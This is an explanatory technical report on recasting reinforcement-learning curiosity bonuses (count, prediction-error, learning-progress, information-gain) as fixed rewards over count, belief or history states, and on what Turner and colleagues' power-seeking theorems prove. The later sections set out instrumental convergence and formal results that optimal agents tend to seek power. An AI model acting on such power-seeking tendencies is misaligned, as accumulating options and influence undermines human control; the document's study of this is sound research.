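# Curiosity bonuses as fixed rewards over belief or history states, and whether power-seeking theorems then apply

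## Why a curiosity bonus is not a fixed reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and in most applications it measures success at a task. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for novelty or for learning, for example when it enters a room it has rarely visited or sees something it failed to predict. Researchers add such bonuses because task rewards are often too rare for an agent to find by chance.

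A separate body of theory concerns agents that pursue their reward perfectly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved its central results, which show that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. These theorems assume a fixed reward, so a given state yields the same reward on the first visit and on the thousandth. A curiosity bonus changes as the agent learns, which raises the question of whether the theorems cover an agent rewarded for learning.

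### States, policies and what the agent can see

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. Its defining property is that the next state depends only on the current state and action (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, a robot might move around a building with a hall and two rooms, A and B. From the hall it can enter either room, and from a room it can only return to the hall. If the door to A jams one time in ten, that probability stays the same however often the robot has tried the door.

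A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "from the hall, always enter A". The discount rate, a number γ that is usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from every state. If each entry into A gives a reward of 1 and each entry into B gives 0.6, the optimal policy always enters A, and a record of past trips would not improve it. More generally, any finite MDP with a fixed reward and γ below 1 has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

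Under partial observability, an agent receives observations instead of the state and has to act on what it has observed so far. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents in a small, partially observable grid maze. An object near the start shows which way to turn at a distant fork. The object is out of sight by the time the agent reaches the fork, so an agent without memory has to guess and is right half the time.

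### Four bonuses

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) counts a reward as intrinsic if it is computed using only what the agent observes during its lifetime. The agent usually maximises a sum, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) writes as the task reward plus β times the curiosity bonus, where β sets the bonus's weight.

| Bonus | Formula (up to the weight β) | Intuition |
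|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 1/√N(s) | A state the agent has rarely visited probably still holds something new. |
| Prediction error | ‖f(s, a) − s′‖² | A bad forecast marks something the agent does not yet understand. |
| Learning progress | e(before) − e(after) | Getting better at predicting pays; merely being wrong does not. |
| Information gain | Σ new(θ) · log₂[new(θ)/old(θ)] | Evidence that moves a belief a long way pays a lot. |

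Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one. The function f is the agent's model of its environment, which predicts the next state, and s′ is the actual next state. The term e is the model's error on a transition, before and after a learning update. In the last row, θ ranges over the environments the agent considers possible, and "old" and "new" are its belief states (probability distributions over those environments) before and after the observation. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

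None of these ideas is new. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) credits the count formula to Strehl and Littman (2008). *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces prediction error and learning progress to Schmidhuber (1991), and information gain to Lindley (1956). The count formula uses a square root because the variance of an average over N samples falls as 1/N, so its standard deviation falls as 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks the remaining uncertainty.

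One of the newer uses of these methods is training language models. The reward there is typically sparse because only the final answer is scored for correctness, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names exploration as a central challenge for that reason. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a count-based bonus. Its "state" is the text the model has generated so far, which hardly ever repeats word for word, so a simple tally would not work. Instead, a second network is trained to predict a fresh string of random coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, on every visit to a state. Because the flips are unpredictable, the network's best output is their average, and the average of n fair flips has a mean square of 1/n. Squaring the output therefore gives an estimate of 1/n without an explicit count, and similar texts share their counts. The paper reports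 better results than strong baselines on mathematics problems and on writing database queries.

A bonus for language models can also depend on the model's own confidence. *CDE* (2025) describes one that rewards answers to which the model assigned a low probability and is capped so that it doesn't outweigh the original reward.

### One state, many rewards

With β = 1, the count bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the second, 0.58 on the third and 0.5 on the fourth. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier sightings of an observation. This gives the same values.

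The bonus cannot be written as a function R of the physical state, meaning the state of the environment without the agent's own records, because R(A) would have to be both 1 and 0.71. Letting R also depend on the action and the next state does not help, because the robot can make the same trip from the hall into A four times and receive a different bonus each time. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list a harsher variant that gives 1 for the first visit and 0 for every later one, so R(A) would have to be both 1 and 0.

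The reward is non-stationary in the sense that the reward for the same physical transition depends on what happened earlier. The bonus formula, 1/√N, stays the same, but N depends on the agent's past, and the physical state of room A does not contain it. Randomness alone does not make a reward non-stationary. A slot machine that pays 1 with probability one half has a fixed expected reward of 0.5, which an MDP can handle without trouble.

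The difference affects which behaviour is best, as an illustrative calculation shows (it is not taken from any paper). Suppose the doors work perfectly, the robot makes four trips from the hall, and there is no discounting. We can leave out the hall's own bonus because it is the same whatever the robot does. A policy that always enters A collects 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.5 ≈ 2.78, while alternating between the rooms collects 1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 3.41. A deterministic policy that depends only on the physical state cannot alternate, because the robot stands in the same hall each time. Tossing a fair coin in the hall averages about 3.27, which is better than always entering A but worse than alternating. The best rule is to enter the room with fewer visits, and the robot needs its visit counts to follow it.

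Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the problem as one of partial observability. If the agent cannot see the counts, part of what determines its reward is hidden from it, and an optimal policy that depends only on the current state is no longer guaranteed to exist. They give the example of a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. This reward seems to change for no reason to an agent without a clock, but it is an ordinary fixed reward if the agent knows whether the step is odd or even. They add that practitioners still tend to pair count bonuses with algorithms designed to find memoryless policies.

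The other three bonuses also change, though not all in the same way. Prediction error changes because the weights of the predicting network change. In random network distillation, a widely used version, the agent trains one network to imitate the output of another that stays fixed and random. As *SuS* (2026) explains, the imitation improves on states the agent visits often, so the error there falls. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) describes exploration bonuses as typically high at first and lower with experience. Learning progress need not follow that pattern, because it rewards the drop in error. If the model's error on some transition is 8, 7, 3 and 3 over successive updates, the bonuses are 1, 4 and 0, so the second is larger than the first. Prediction error may not fall at all where the environment is noisy.

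The information gain available in a place can change before the agent has ever been there. Suppose a switch in room A either controls a lamp or does nothing, and the robot gives each possibility probability one half. The first press shows which is true and gives a bonus of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. A second press gives no bonus. If the robot also knows that the switch in room B is wired the same way, the first press in room A removes the bonus for that switch too, even if the robot has never entered room B.

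Freezing the agent's model does not stop the drift. Elmoznino and colleagues use a world model that is trained in advance and then frozen, so no weights change while the agent explores. But it is a sequence model, which takes in the history so far as context for each forecast. The surprise at a given state therefore depends on that history, and the same state can earn different bonuses at different points in one run. Resetting the records does not remove this dependence either. Malegaonkar and colleagues distinguish lifelong bonuses, which score a state against everything the agent has ever experienced, from episodic ones, which start afresh with each episode. An episodic count bonus returns to 1 for the first visit in the next episode, but it still shrinks with repeat visits within that episode.

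The bonus that Zhang and colleagues give their language model is even further from a separate reward for each state. They add up the estimated variances along a whole chain of reasoning and then take the square root, so each step's contribution depends on all the others. With a variance of 1 at each of 100 steps, the bonus is 10, whereas separate step bonuses would add up to 100.

Some intrinsic rewards are fixed. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes next, and Belikov points out that it depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy. In his grid example, the central cell has four moves to four different neighbours and scores 2 bits on every visit. Such a reward is an ordinary function of the physical state, so the difficulty about learning does not arise.

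### Where the theorems need a fixed reward

The theorems are based on the informal idea of instrumental convergence, which is that some means serve so many different ends that agents with very different goals would probably all pursue them. Turner and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of this idea, and they wrote partly to answer sceptics who think people who talk of power-hungry machines are projecting human instincts onto them. They informally define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An action is power-seeking when it leads to states in which the agent has more of that ability.

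Turner and colleagues give an example in which curiosity seems to fit this picture. Citing experiments by Burda and colleagues, they mention that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps an agent both to finish the game and to satisfy its curiosity, since a dead agent sees nothing new. Their theorems make a different type of claim, about most reward functions in a given environment. A reward function in their sense is a list of real numbers, one for each state. "Most" refers to such lists, and POWER, their formal measure of power, also averages over them.

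The count bonus is not such a list. In Turner and colleagues' framework, a policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the expected discounted number of visits to each state times that state's reward. Apart from discounting, four visits to a state must therefore bring four times as much reward as one. Under the count bonus they bring 2.78 times as much, so no choice of numbers for the list can reproduce it. The policies in their framework also depend only on the current state, which rules out the robot's best plan of alternating between A and B.

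Turner and colleagues name intrinsic motivation among the things an observer might not know about an agent's reward, and they represent that ignorance with distributions over reward functions. These distributions cover a curiosity bonus only if it can be written as one number per state, which is impossible when the states are physical states.

A snapshot of the bonuses at any given moment is a list with one number per physical state, and the theorems apply to an agent that maximises that list, but such an agent treats the current bonuses as permanent. After a single trip to A, A is worth 0.71 in the snapshot and B is worth 1, so the optimal policy is to enter B for ever. Over the three remaining trips that plan earns about 2.28, against 2.41 for returning to A once. An agent that takes a new snapshot before every trip visits each room twice and does well in this small building, but no single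 snapshot explains why. The rooms have equal values before the first and third trips, so every order of visits is optimal, while before the second and fourth the values differ and the only optimal plan is to enter the better room every time. Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead make the counts part of the state, so that room A after one visit and room A after two are different states and can have different rewards.

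## How the bonus becomes a fixed reward

A curiosity bonus that changes over time becomes a fixed function once the agent's records count as part of the state. The augmented state is the physical state together with whatever else the bonus depends on. The recast reward is the same bonus written as a fixed function of augmented states, or of transitions between them. The added part can be a short summary (such as a table of counts), the agent's belief about its environment, or the full history.

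### Counts and other summaries

In their method, Stationary Objectives For Exploration (SOFE), Creus Castanyer and colleagues write the bonus as B(s, a, s′ | φ), where φ is everything in the formula that changes during training. They feed φ to the agent along with its usual observation. For a count bonus, φ is the table of visit counts.

In the building with a hall and two rooms, A and B, the augmented state lists the robot's location and the number of times it has visited each room. The robot starts in (hall, 0, 0), and its first trip to A takes it to (A, 1, 0). If it returns to the hall and enters A again, it arrives in (A, 2, 0). The recast reward is 1/√m for (A, m, n) and 1/√n for (B, m, n), so the robot receives 1 for the first arrival and about 0.71 for the second.

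The rule "enter the room with fewer visits" uses only the current augmented state, so it is now a memoryless policy, and it still earns 3.41 over four trips. However, the augmented state space is larger. Over four trips, the hall becomes 15 states, one for each pair of counts that add up to four or less. Without a limit on the number of trips, it becomes infinitely many states, which is a problem for theorems about finite MDPs.

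SOFE treats two other bonuses in the same way. E3B is a count-like bonus for large observations such as images. An encoder ψ turns each observation into a vector, and the agent keeps a matrix C, the sum of ψψᵀ over everything seen so far. The bonus is ψ(s′)ᵀC⁻¹ψ(s′), which is small if earlier vectors point in the same direction. If every state has its own coordinate, C has the visit counts on its diagonal and the bonus is 1/N. For E3B, φ is C. Surprise maximisation fits a normal distribution to the states visited so far and gives a bonus of −log p(s′), so states that are less likely under that distribution get a larger bonus. Its φ is the mean and variance of the distribution.

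SOFE requires that the agent can update φ after every step using only the latest transition. Counts and C both meet this requirement, because a visit adds one to a single count and an observation adds one term to C. For the normal distribution, the augmented state must also contain the number of observations, which the paper doesn't list. The update to the mean depends on that number, since a mean over 9 observations moves a tenth of the way towards the next one and a mean over 99 moves a hundredth of the way. Without it, the next augmented state depends on something outside the current one, so the process isn't an MDP even though the reward formula is fixed.

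Creus Castanyer and colleagues also assume that φ is the only thing hidden from the agent. In a footnote, they explain when this holds and give grid environments as an example. The assumption fails in the maze with an object near the start and a fork at the far end, because the agent can't infer from visit counts which way the object pointed. In such cases SOFE makes the reward less erratic but does not produce a fully observed MDP.

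Malegaonkar and colleagues give a precise condition that also covers partial observability. They state it for reward machines, finite automata that track the part of the history relevant to the reward. The automaton's state x is sufficient if conditioning on the current observation, x and the action gives the same probabilities for the next observation and reward as conditioning on the entire record.

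### Whether the extra input helps

Putting φ into the state makes the objective fixed but also gives the agent many more states to learn about. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks are better at generalising over a larger set of states than at tracking a changing reward. Their 2023–24 experiments mostly support this.

In three 32 × 32 mazes without a goal, agents that saw their counts generally covered more ground than agents that received the same bonus without seeing them. In a maze with a goal 75 well-chosen moves away, three of the learning algorithms (A2C, PPO and PPO with a recurrent network) came close to the best possible score only with SOFE. With E3B, agents consistently reached the goals of randomly generated image-based mazes only when they received the extra input, a 512 × 512 matrix. Most of these comparisons average six training runs, a small sample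 for methods whose results vary so much from run to run.

A recurrent network has a memory and could in principle learn to compute the counts from what it has seen. It still did better when it received them directly, so some of SOFE's benefit must come from making the information easy to use.

DeepSea is a harder test, in which the agent falls one row per step through an N × N grid and chooses left or right each time. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the agent reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1, only if it moves right at every step. The baseline for comparison is DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and a separate one to do the task.

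| Grid size | DeRL-A2C | DeRL-PPO | DeRL-DQN | SOFE-A2C | SOFE-PPO | SOFE-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

SOFE's best score is slightly below DeRL's at size 10, clearly below it at 14, and above it at 20 and 30. The difference at 24 is only 0.02, which means little with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27. With DQN, SOFE scores higher than DeRL at the three larger sizes, but with A2C it scores lower at four of the five. The paper's claim that SOFE does better on the harder versions is therefore true only of its best variant.

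Another experiment shows that trained agents use the table. The experimenters gave an agent a false table that recorded visits to every location except one, and the agent went to that location.

No direct replication of SOFE seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In the closest later work, Malegaonkar and colleagues did the opposite of SOFE by withholding the bonus's statistics from the policy, so the network had to rely on its own memory. Their task required the agent to discover an invisible path by trial and error and remember it. Adding E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, a recurrent network, from 0.14 to 0.18, and that of GatedDeltaNet, a newer design, from 0.17 to 0.63. The success rate of a network without memory fell from 0.06 to zero. Because the task itself requires memory, these figures don't isolate the effect of knowing one's own counts, but they do show that the same bonus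 affects success very differently across networks.

### Beliefs

A count table says where the agent has been, but not what it has concluded. A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) includes the conclusions. Its states combine the physical state with the agent's information about an environment it does not fully know. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, start from a prior p(M) over the MDPs the agent might be in, all with the same states, actions and discount rate. The BAMDP is then the tuple (S̄, A, R̄, T̄, T̄₀, γ):

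- S̄ = S × H, so each state ⟨s, h⟩ is a physical state s together with the history h of states, actions and rewards.
- A and γ are the actions and discount rate of the underlying MDPs.
- R̄(⟨s, h⟩, a) is the expected reward for action a in s, averaged over the posterior p(M | h), which is the prior updated on the history.
- T̄ gives the probability of each next physical state and reward, averaged over the same posterior, and adds what happened to h.
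- T̄₀ gives the starting probabilities, averaged over the prior.

None of these functions changes while the agent learns. The prior and Bayes' rule determine in advance what the agent will believe after any history, so a change of belief is just a move from one state to another.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step, and moving between it and a nearby bush subtracts 5. With probability 0.1 the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar finds out which by taking one bite. The discount rate is 0.95.

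Eating on the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If the caterpillar instead tries the bush and finds food, it stays, which is worth 150/0.05 = 3,000 from the first bite. If it finds none, it gets nothing for that bite, loses 5 returning to the weed and eats there from then on, which is worth 0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420 ≈ 374. The average is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637. Discounting this by one step and subtracting 5 for the first move gives −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, which is more than 420, so the caterpillar should try the bush.

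A caterpillar that ignores its own future learning would wrongly stay on the weed, because it would compare plans such as "go to the bush and stay whatever happens", worth 280, with "eat on the weed", worth 420. Trying the bush has extra value because the caterpillar can act differently after the bite. The BAMDP can represent this because "at the bush, food found" and "at the bush, no food" are different states. Staying can still be the better choice for an impatient caterpillar. At γ = 0.8, by the same arithmetic, the weed is worth 105 and trying the bush about 100.5.

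This problem doesn't need the full history. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses states that pair the physical state with the belief and leave out the rest of the history. The caterpillar's belief is one number, the probability that the bush has food, and it can only be 0, 0.1 or 1. With two plants and three possible beliefs, there are six states, however long the caterpillar lives.

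So far the caterpillar's only reward has been food. An information-gain bonus adds a reward to the transitions in which the belief changes. A bite that reveals food moves the belief from 0.1 to 1 and earns log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits. A bite that reveals nothing moves it to 0 and earns log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. Later bites earn no bonus. The bonus for each transition between belief states is therefore a fixed number.

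The idea is much older than its use with neural networks. Lidayan and colleagues credit the BAMDP to Bellman and Kalaba (1959) and Martin (1967), and the view of a learning algorithm as a policy on BAMDP states to Duff (2002). They use the BAMDP to find bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. In the basic BAMDP, the agent explores only because knowledge helps it earn the task reward. Work on rewarding the acquisition of information itself also goes back decades. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022) cites a 1995 paper by Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber on "reinforcement driven information acquisition", and "Planning to Be Surprised: Optimal Bayesian Exploration in Dynamic Environments" by Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011).

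### Full histories

The most general option is to keep the full history h, which Viteri and colleagues define as the sequence of action–observation pairs so far. They write several bonuses as functions of it. The count bonus depends on how often an observation occurs in h. A surprise bonus is −log₂ q(o | h, a), where q is the agent's forecast of observation o after history h and action a. For information gain, h determines the belief before the observation, and h plus the new pair determines the belief after it.

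This works for any bonus that a program computes from the agent's experience. If the program also uses random numbers, for example to choose which past experiences to train on, the history must include them. A history of observations alone is enough to count observations, but reconstructing a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action also requires the agent's actions.

The drawback of using full histories as states is that there are so many of them. One environment in Viteri and colleagues' paper has three actions and four observations, so there are 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences of five action-observation pairs. A table that only counts the four observations has 56 possible contents after five steps. Using the table as the state merges histories that lead to the same counts, while using the full history keeps them separate. The choice therefore changes which states the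 agent can reach by more than one route, but doesn't change the bonus.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes rewards that vary because their rule is revised from rewards that vary because a fixed rule receives different inputs. A fixed function of an evolving belief belongs to the second group. The paper puts changing curiosity bonuses in the first group, since the learner revises their parameters during training. Augmentation moves them to the second by treating those parameters as input. The bonus still varies, but only because its input changes.

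This works only if the parameters change according to a fixed rule. The bonus weight in Caron and colleagues may shrink with the time step, and adding a clock to the state easily accounts for that. But if a researcher looks at the learning curves halfway through and decides to halve the weight, nothing in the agent's records determines that decision, so the reward itself has changed.

### What each bonus has to store

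| Bonus | What the augmented state needs besides the physical state |
|---|---|
| Count | The number of visits to each state |
| First visit only | A list of the states already visited |
| E3B | The matrix C, and the encoder's training state if it is still learning |
| Fitted normal distribution | Mean, variance and number of observations |
| Information gain | The belief |
| Learning progress | The model, with whatever determines its next update |
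| Prediction error of a neural network | The weights, with whatever determines their next update |
| Surprise under a frozen sequence model | The history that the model takes as context |

For E3B, Creus Castanyer and colleagues say C is the only part of the formula that changes, but that is strictly true only if the encoder is frozen. Malegaonkar and colleagues describe a version in which the encoder is a trained network. Two agents with the same C but different encoders could then give the same image different bonuses.

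Learning progress works as a fixed reward on transitions, because the old augmented state contains the old model and the new one contains the new model. A reward on single states requires more information in the state. In the earlier example, the model's error went 8, 7, 3, 3, giving bonuses of 1, 4 and 0. The error was 3 after both the second and third updates, but the bonuses differed. For the reward to depend only on the current state, that state must therefore contain either both models and the transition on which they are compared, or just the last bonus.

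A bonus based on a neural network's prediction error requires the most information in the state. The network's current weights determine the current bonus, but not the next weights. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) alternates between fitting a model to a stored set of past transitions and improving the policy. Two agents with identical weights but different stored transitions would receive the same bonus for the same step now, but different bonuses after the next round of fitting. The state must therefore include the stored transitions, the position in the training schedule, any running averages the optimiser keeps, and, if training is to be reproducible step by step, the state of the random number generator.

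Lidayan and colleagues describe a popular curiosity method with three networks: one extracts features from the observation, one infers the action from the features before and after it, and one predicts the next features. The bonus is the third network's prediction error, but all three networks learn from the agent's experience, so all three belong in the state. For a toy environment with eight states and three actions, they replace the predictor with a rule that forecasts the next state that has most often followed the current state and action. Given a fixed rule for ties, a table of at most 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 transition counts can then replace the networks in the state.

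In a simple example from the same paper, an agent faces 100 levers and receives a bonus for the variety (the entropy) of its last ten pulls. The number of times each lever appears among those ten is enough to compute the current bonus but not the next one. After the next pull, the oldest of the ten drops out, and the counts don't show which lever that was, so the state must hold the ten pulls in order.

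### Information gain as a reward for knowing

For an agent that discounts the future, information gain can be turned into a reward on belief states alone, even though it rewards a change of belief and so seems to need a reward on transitions. The short derivation below was written for this report and is not a published theorem, although two of its steps are well known.

Let b be the belief before an observation and b′ the belief after it. Define Φ(b) = Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), the negative entropy of the belief. It is 0 when the agent is certain and −log₂ K when K environments are equally likely. Splitting the logarithm in the formula for information gain gives

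gain = Σ b′(θ) log₂[b′(θ)/b(θ)] = Φ(b′) − Σ b′(θ) log₂ b(θ).

Now average over the observations the agent might make, weighted by its own forecast q(o). By Bayes' rule, b′(θ) = b(θ) p(o | θ)/q(o). Multiplying by q(o) and summing over all observations gives back b(θ), so on average the new belief equals the old one. The last term therefore averages to Φ(b), and

E[gain] = E[Φ(b′)] − Φ(b).

The expected gain equals the expected fall in entropy, a result that Viteri and colleagues credit to Lindley. For example, the caterpillar's bite gains 3.32 bits with probability 0.1 and 0.15 bits with probability 0.9, an average of 0.47 bits. This matches the fall in the belief's entropy, which goes from 0.47 bits to 0 in either case.

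The next step is to split the difference into two parts:

Φ(b′) − Φ(b) = [γΦ(b′) − Φ(b)] + (1 − γ)Φ(b′).

When we add up the part in square brackets over T steps, with discounting, every term cancels except the first and the last, leaving γᵀΦ(b_T) − Φ(b₀). Bahrpeyma sets out this identity for rewards of that form. With finitely many possible environments Φ is bounded, so γᵀΦ(b_T) vanishes as T grows. For each policy, the expected discounted sum of gains is therefore the expected value of

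−Φ(b₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Φ(b_{t+1}), with t running from 0 upwards.

The starting belief b₀ does not depend on what the agent does, and 1 − γ is a positive constant. An agent that maximises discounted information gain therefore ranks policies exactly as it would if it received the plain reward Φ(b′) on arriving in each belief state b′. Rewarding the agent for the state it is leaving instead gives the same ranking, because this only adds the constant Φ(b₀) and rescales the rest.

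A fair coin under a cup provides a check. The coin has already landed and the agent can lift the cup at any time. Before it looks, Φ = −1. Afterwards Φ = 0, and the gain is 1 bit. With γ = 0.9:

| Plan | Discounted gain | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Look on the first step | 1 | 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1 |
| Look on the second step | 0.9 | 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9 |
| Never look | 0 | 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0 |

In the last row, −10 is the discounted sum of −1 at every step. The plain reward penalizes the agent for each step it remains uncertain, so the agent looks at once. If the agent also has a task reward, and the bonus has weight β, the combined reward on the BAMDP is the task reward plus β(1 − γ)Φ(b′). At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, each bit of remaining uncertainty lowers the reward by 0.01 per step.

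The two forms lead to the same choices, but they can differ quite a lot over time. Caron and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, information gain converges to zero as the agent collects data. The plain reward meanwhile rises and then stays at its final level.

The equivalence holds only on average, under the agent's own beliefs. If the bush does have food, the caterpillar's bite earns 3.32 bits while the entropy falls by only 0.47, so the two sums differ in that world. If the agent's forecasts are systematically wrong, the sums may differ on average too. The argument also requires γ below 1. Without discounting, the total over T steps is Φ(b_T) − Φ(b₀), so only the final belief matters and the agent has no reason to learn early.

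Caron and colleagues rewrite the bonus differently, because an agent can compute the actual gain only after it has seen the next state, which is awkward for planning. They replace the actual gain with the expected gain, which equals the entropy of the agent's forecast minus the average entropy that would remain if it knew the true environment. For the coin under the cup, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For a fresh toss of a coin known to be fair, it is 1 − 1 = 0, since knowing everything about the coin would not help to predict the toss. The expected gain is a fixed function of the physical state, the belief and the action.

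Some other bonuses for changes in belief don't simplify this way. Viteri and colleagues also consider one equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent gives two possibilities probability one half each. Learning the answer in one step changes each probability by one half, for a bonus of 1. Now suppose a clue first moves the belief to three quarters one way or the other, and the answer follows. The bonus is 0.5 for the clue. For the answer, it is 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 1.5 with probability 1/4, or 0.75 on average. The total averages 1.25, although the agent ends up with the same knowledge.

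The absolute-change bonus can't be written as a function of the belief after a transition minus the same function of the belief before it, because the total would then be the same by either route. It is still a fixed reward on transitions between belief states. It can be a reward on single states only if each state stores the previous belief, or the last bonus, as well as the current belief.

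## What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume

Turner and colleagues start from a rewardless MDP, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and the transition probabilities. The discount rate γ remains a variable. They then ask which actions are optimal under different reward functions, each of which assigns one number to each state. Any tendency that appears across these reward functions must come from the layout of the environment. For a recast curiosity bonus, this is the layout of the augmented states, so it matters which features of a layout the proofs use.

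### Options as visit distributions

The main example has eight states, renamed here for simplicity. From Start, the agent can move to Off, to L0 in the left room or to R0 in the right room. Off is a terminal state, so every action there leads back to Off. From L0, the agent goes to L1 or L2. It can stay at L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it can only return to L1. The right room has the same arrangement, except that the agent can stay at R2 as well as at R1. The agent cannot return to Start or move between the rooms.

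A visit distribution lists the expected discounted number of visits that a policy makes to each state. In the robot's building from the earlier sections, with γ = 0.9, the policy "always enter A" makes 5.26 discounted visits to the hall, 4.74 to A and none to B. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward.

F(s) is the set of visit distributions the agent can produce from state s, which formally represents the agent's options. Off has one such distribution. L1 has two, because the agent can stay or alternate between L1 and L2. R1 has three, because the agent can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there. Start has eleven, of which six go right, four go left and one goes to Off.

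Some options are not uniquely optimal under any reward function. For example, alternating between R1 and R2 cannot do better than staying at whichever has the higher reward. F_nd(s) is the set of options that remain after these dominated ones are removed.

### POWER

The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the most that an agent can expect to earn from s under a given reward. Averaging it over a distribution D of rewards measures how well the agent could pursue a range of goals from s. POWER makes two corrections to this average:

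POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The weights on all later rewards, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns a discounted total into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average future reward per step, assuming the agent pursues each reward function optimally.

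Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At Off, the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in the better of two states, so POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. At L1, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can visit L2 only every other step when L2 has the higher reward.

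These values depend on D. If D always puts a reward of 1 on Off and 0 everywhere else, Off has POWER 1 and R1 has POWER 0. Claiming that R1 has more POWER than Off therefore requires a way to compare them across distributions.

If the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

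### What "for most rewards" means

Turner and colleagues compare actions by their optimality probability, which is the probability that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution D. If the reward function is known, this probability is either 1 or 0.

They then permute the reward, meaning that they keep the same list of numbers and change which state gets which number. All the reward functions obtainable in this way form an orbit. Consider a reward of 1 at every state except one, which has 0. Its orbit has eight members, one for each position of the zero. With γ between 0 and 1, these are the optimal actions at Start:

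| State with reward 0 | Optimal actions at Start |
|---|---|
| Start | left, right, Off |
| Off | left, right |
| L0 | right, Off |
| L1 | right, Off |
| L2 | left, right, Off |
| R0 | left, Off |
| R1 | left, right, Off |
| R2 | left, right, Off |

Right is optimal and left is not when the zero is at L0 or L1. The reverse is true only when the zero is at R0. In the other five cases, both are optimal.

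For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward distribution, the relation "f₁ ≥ f₂ for most distributions" means that every orbit has at least as many members with f₁ > f₂ as with f₁ < f₂. The orbit with a single 1 and seven 0s satisfies this, even though right is the only optimal action in three cases and left is the only optimal action in three. "Most" therefore guarantees only that right is at least as good as left in at least half of each orbit.

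If the rewards of different states are drawn independently from one distribution, permuting the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The orbit of that joint distribution therefore has only one member, so the relation becomes an ordinary inequality.

### Comparing sets of options

This result relies on a symmetry. A set of options X contains a copy of another set X′ if some swap of state labels turns every member of X′ into a member of X. The swap, φ, must exchange states in pairs or leave them unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original labels. In the example, φ exchanges L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Every plan for the left room then becomes a possible plan for the right room, but some plans for the right room don't become possible plans for the left, because the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2.

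Proposition 6.6 concerns POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥ POWER_D(s′, γ) for most bounded D.

States with more options thus tend to have more POWER. If F_nd(s) also has an option outside the copy of F_nd(s′), the reverse relation fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1. R1 has this advantage over L1, and both have it over Off.

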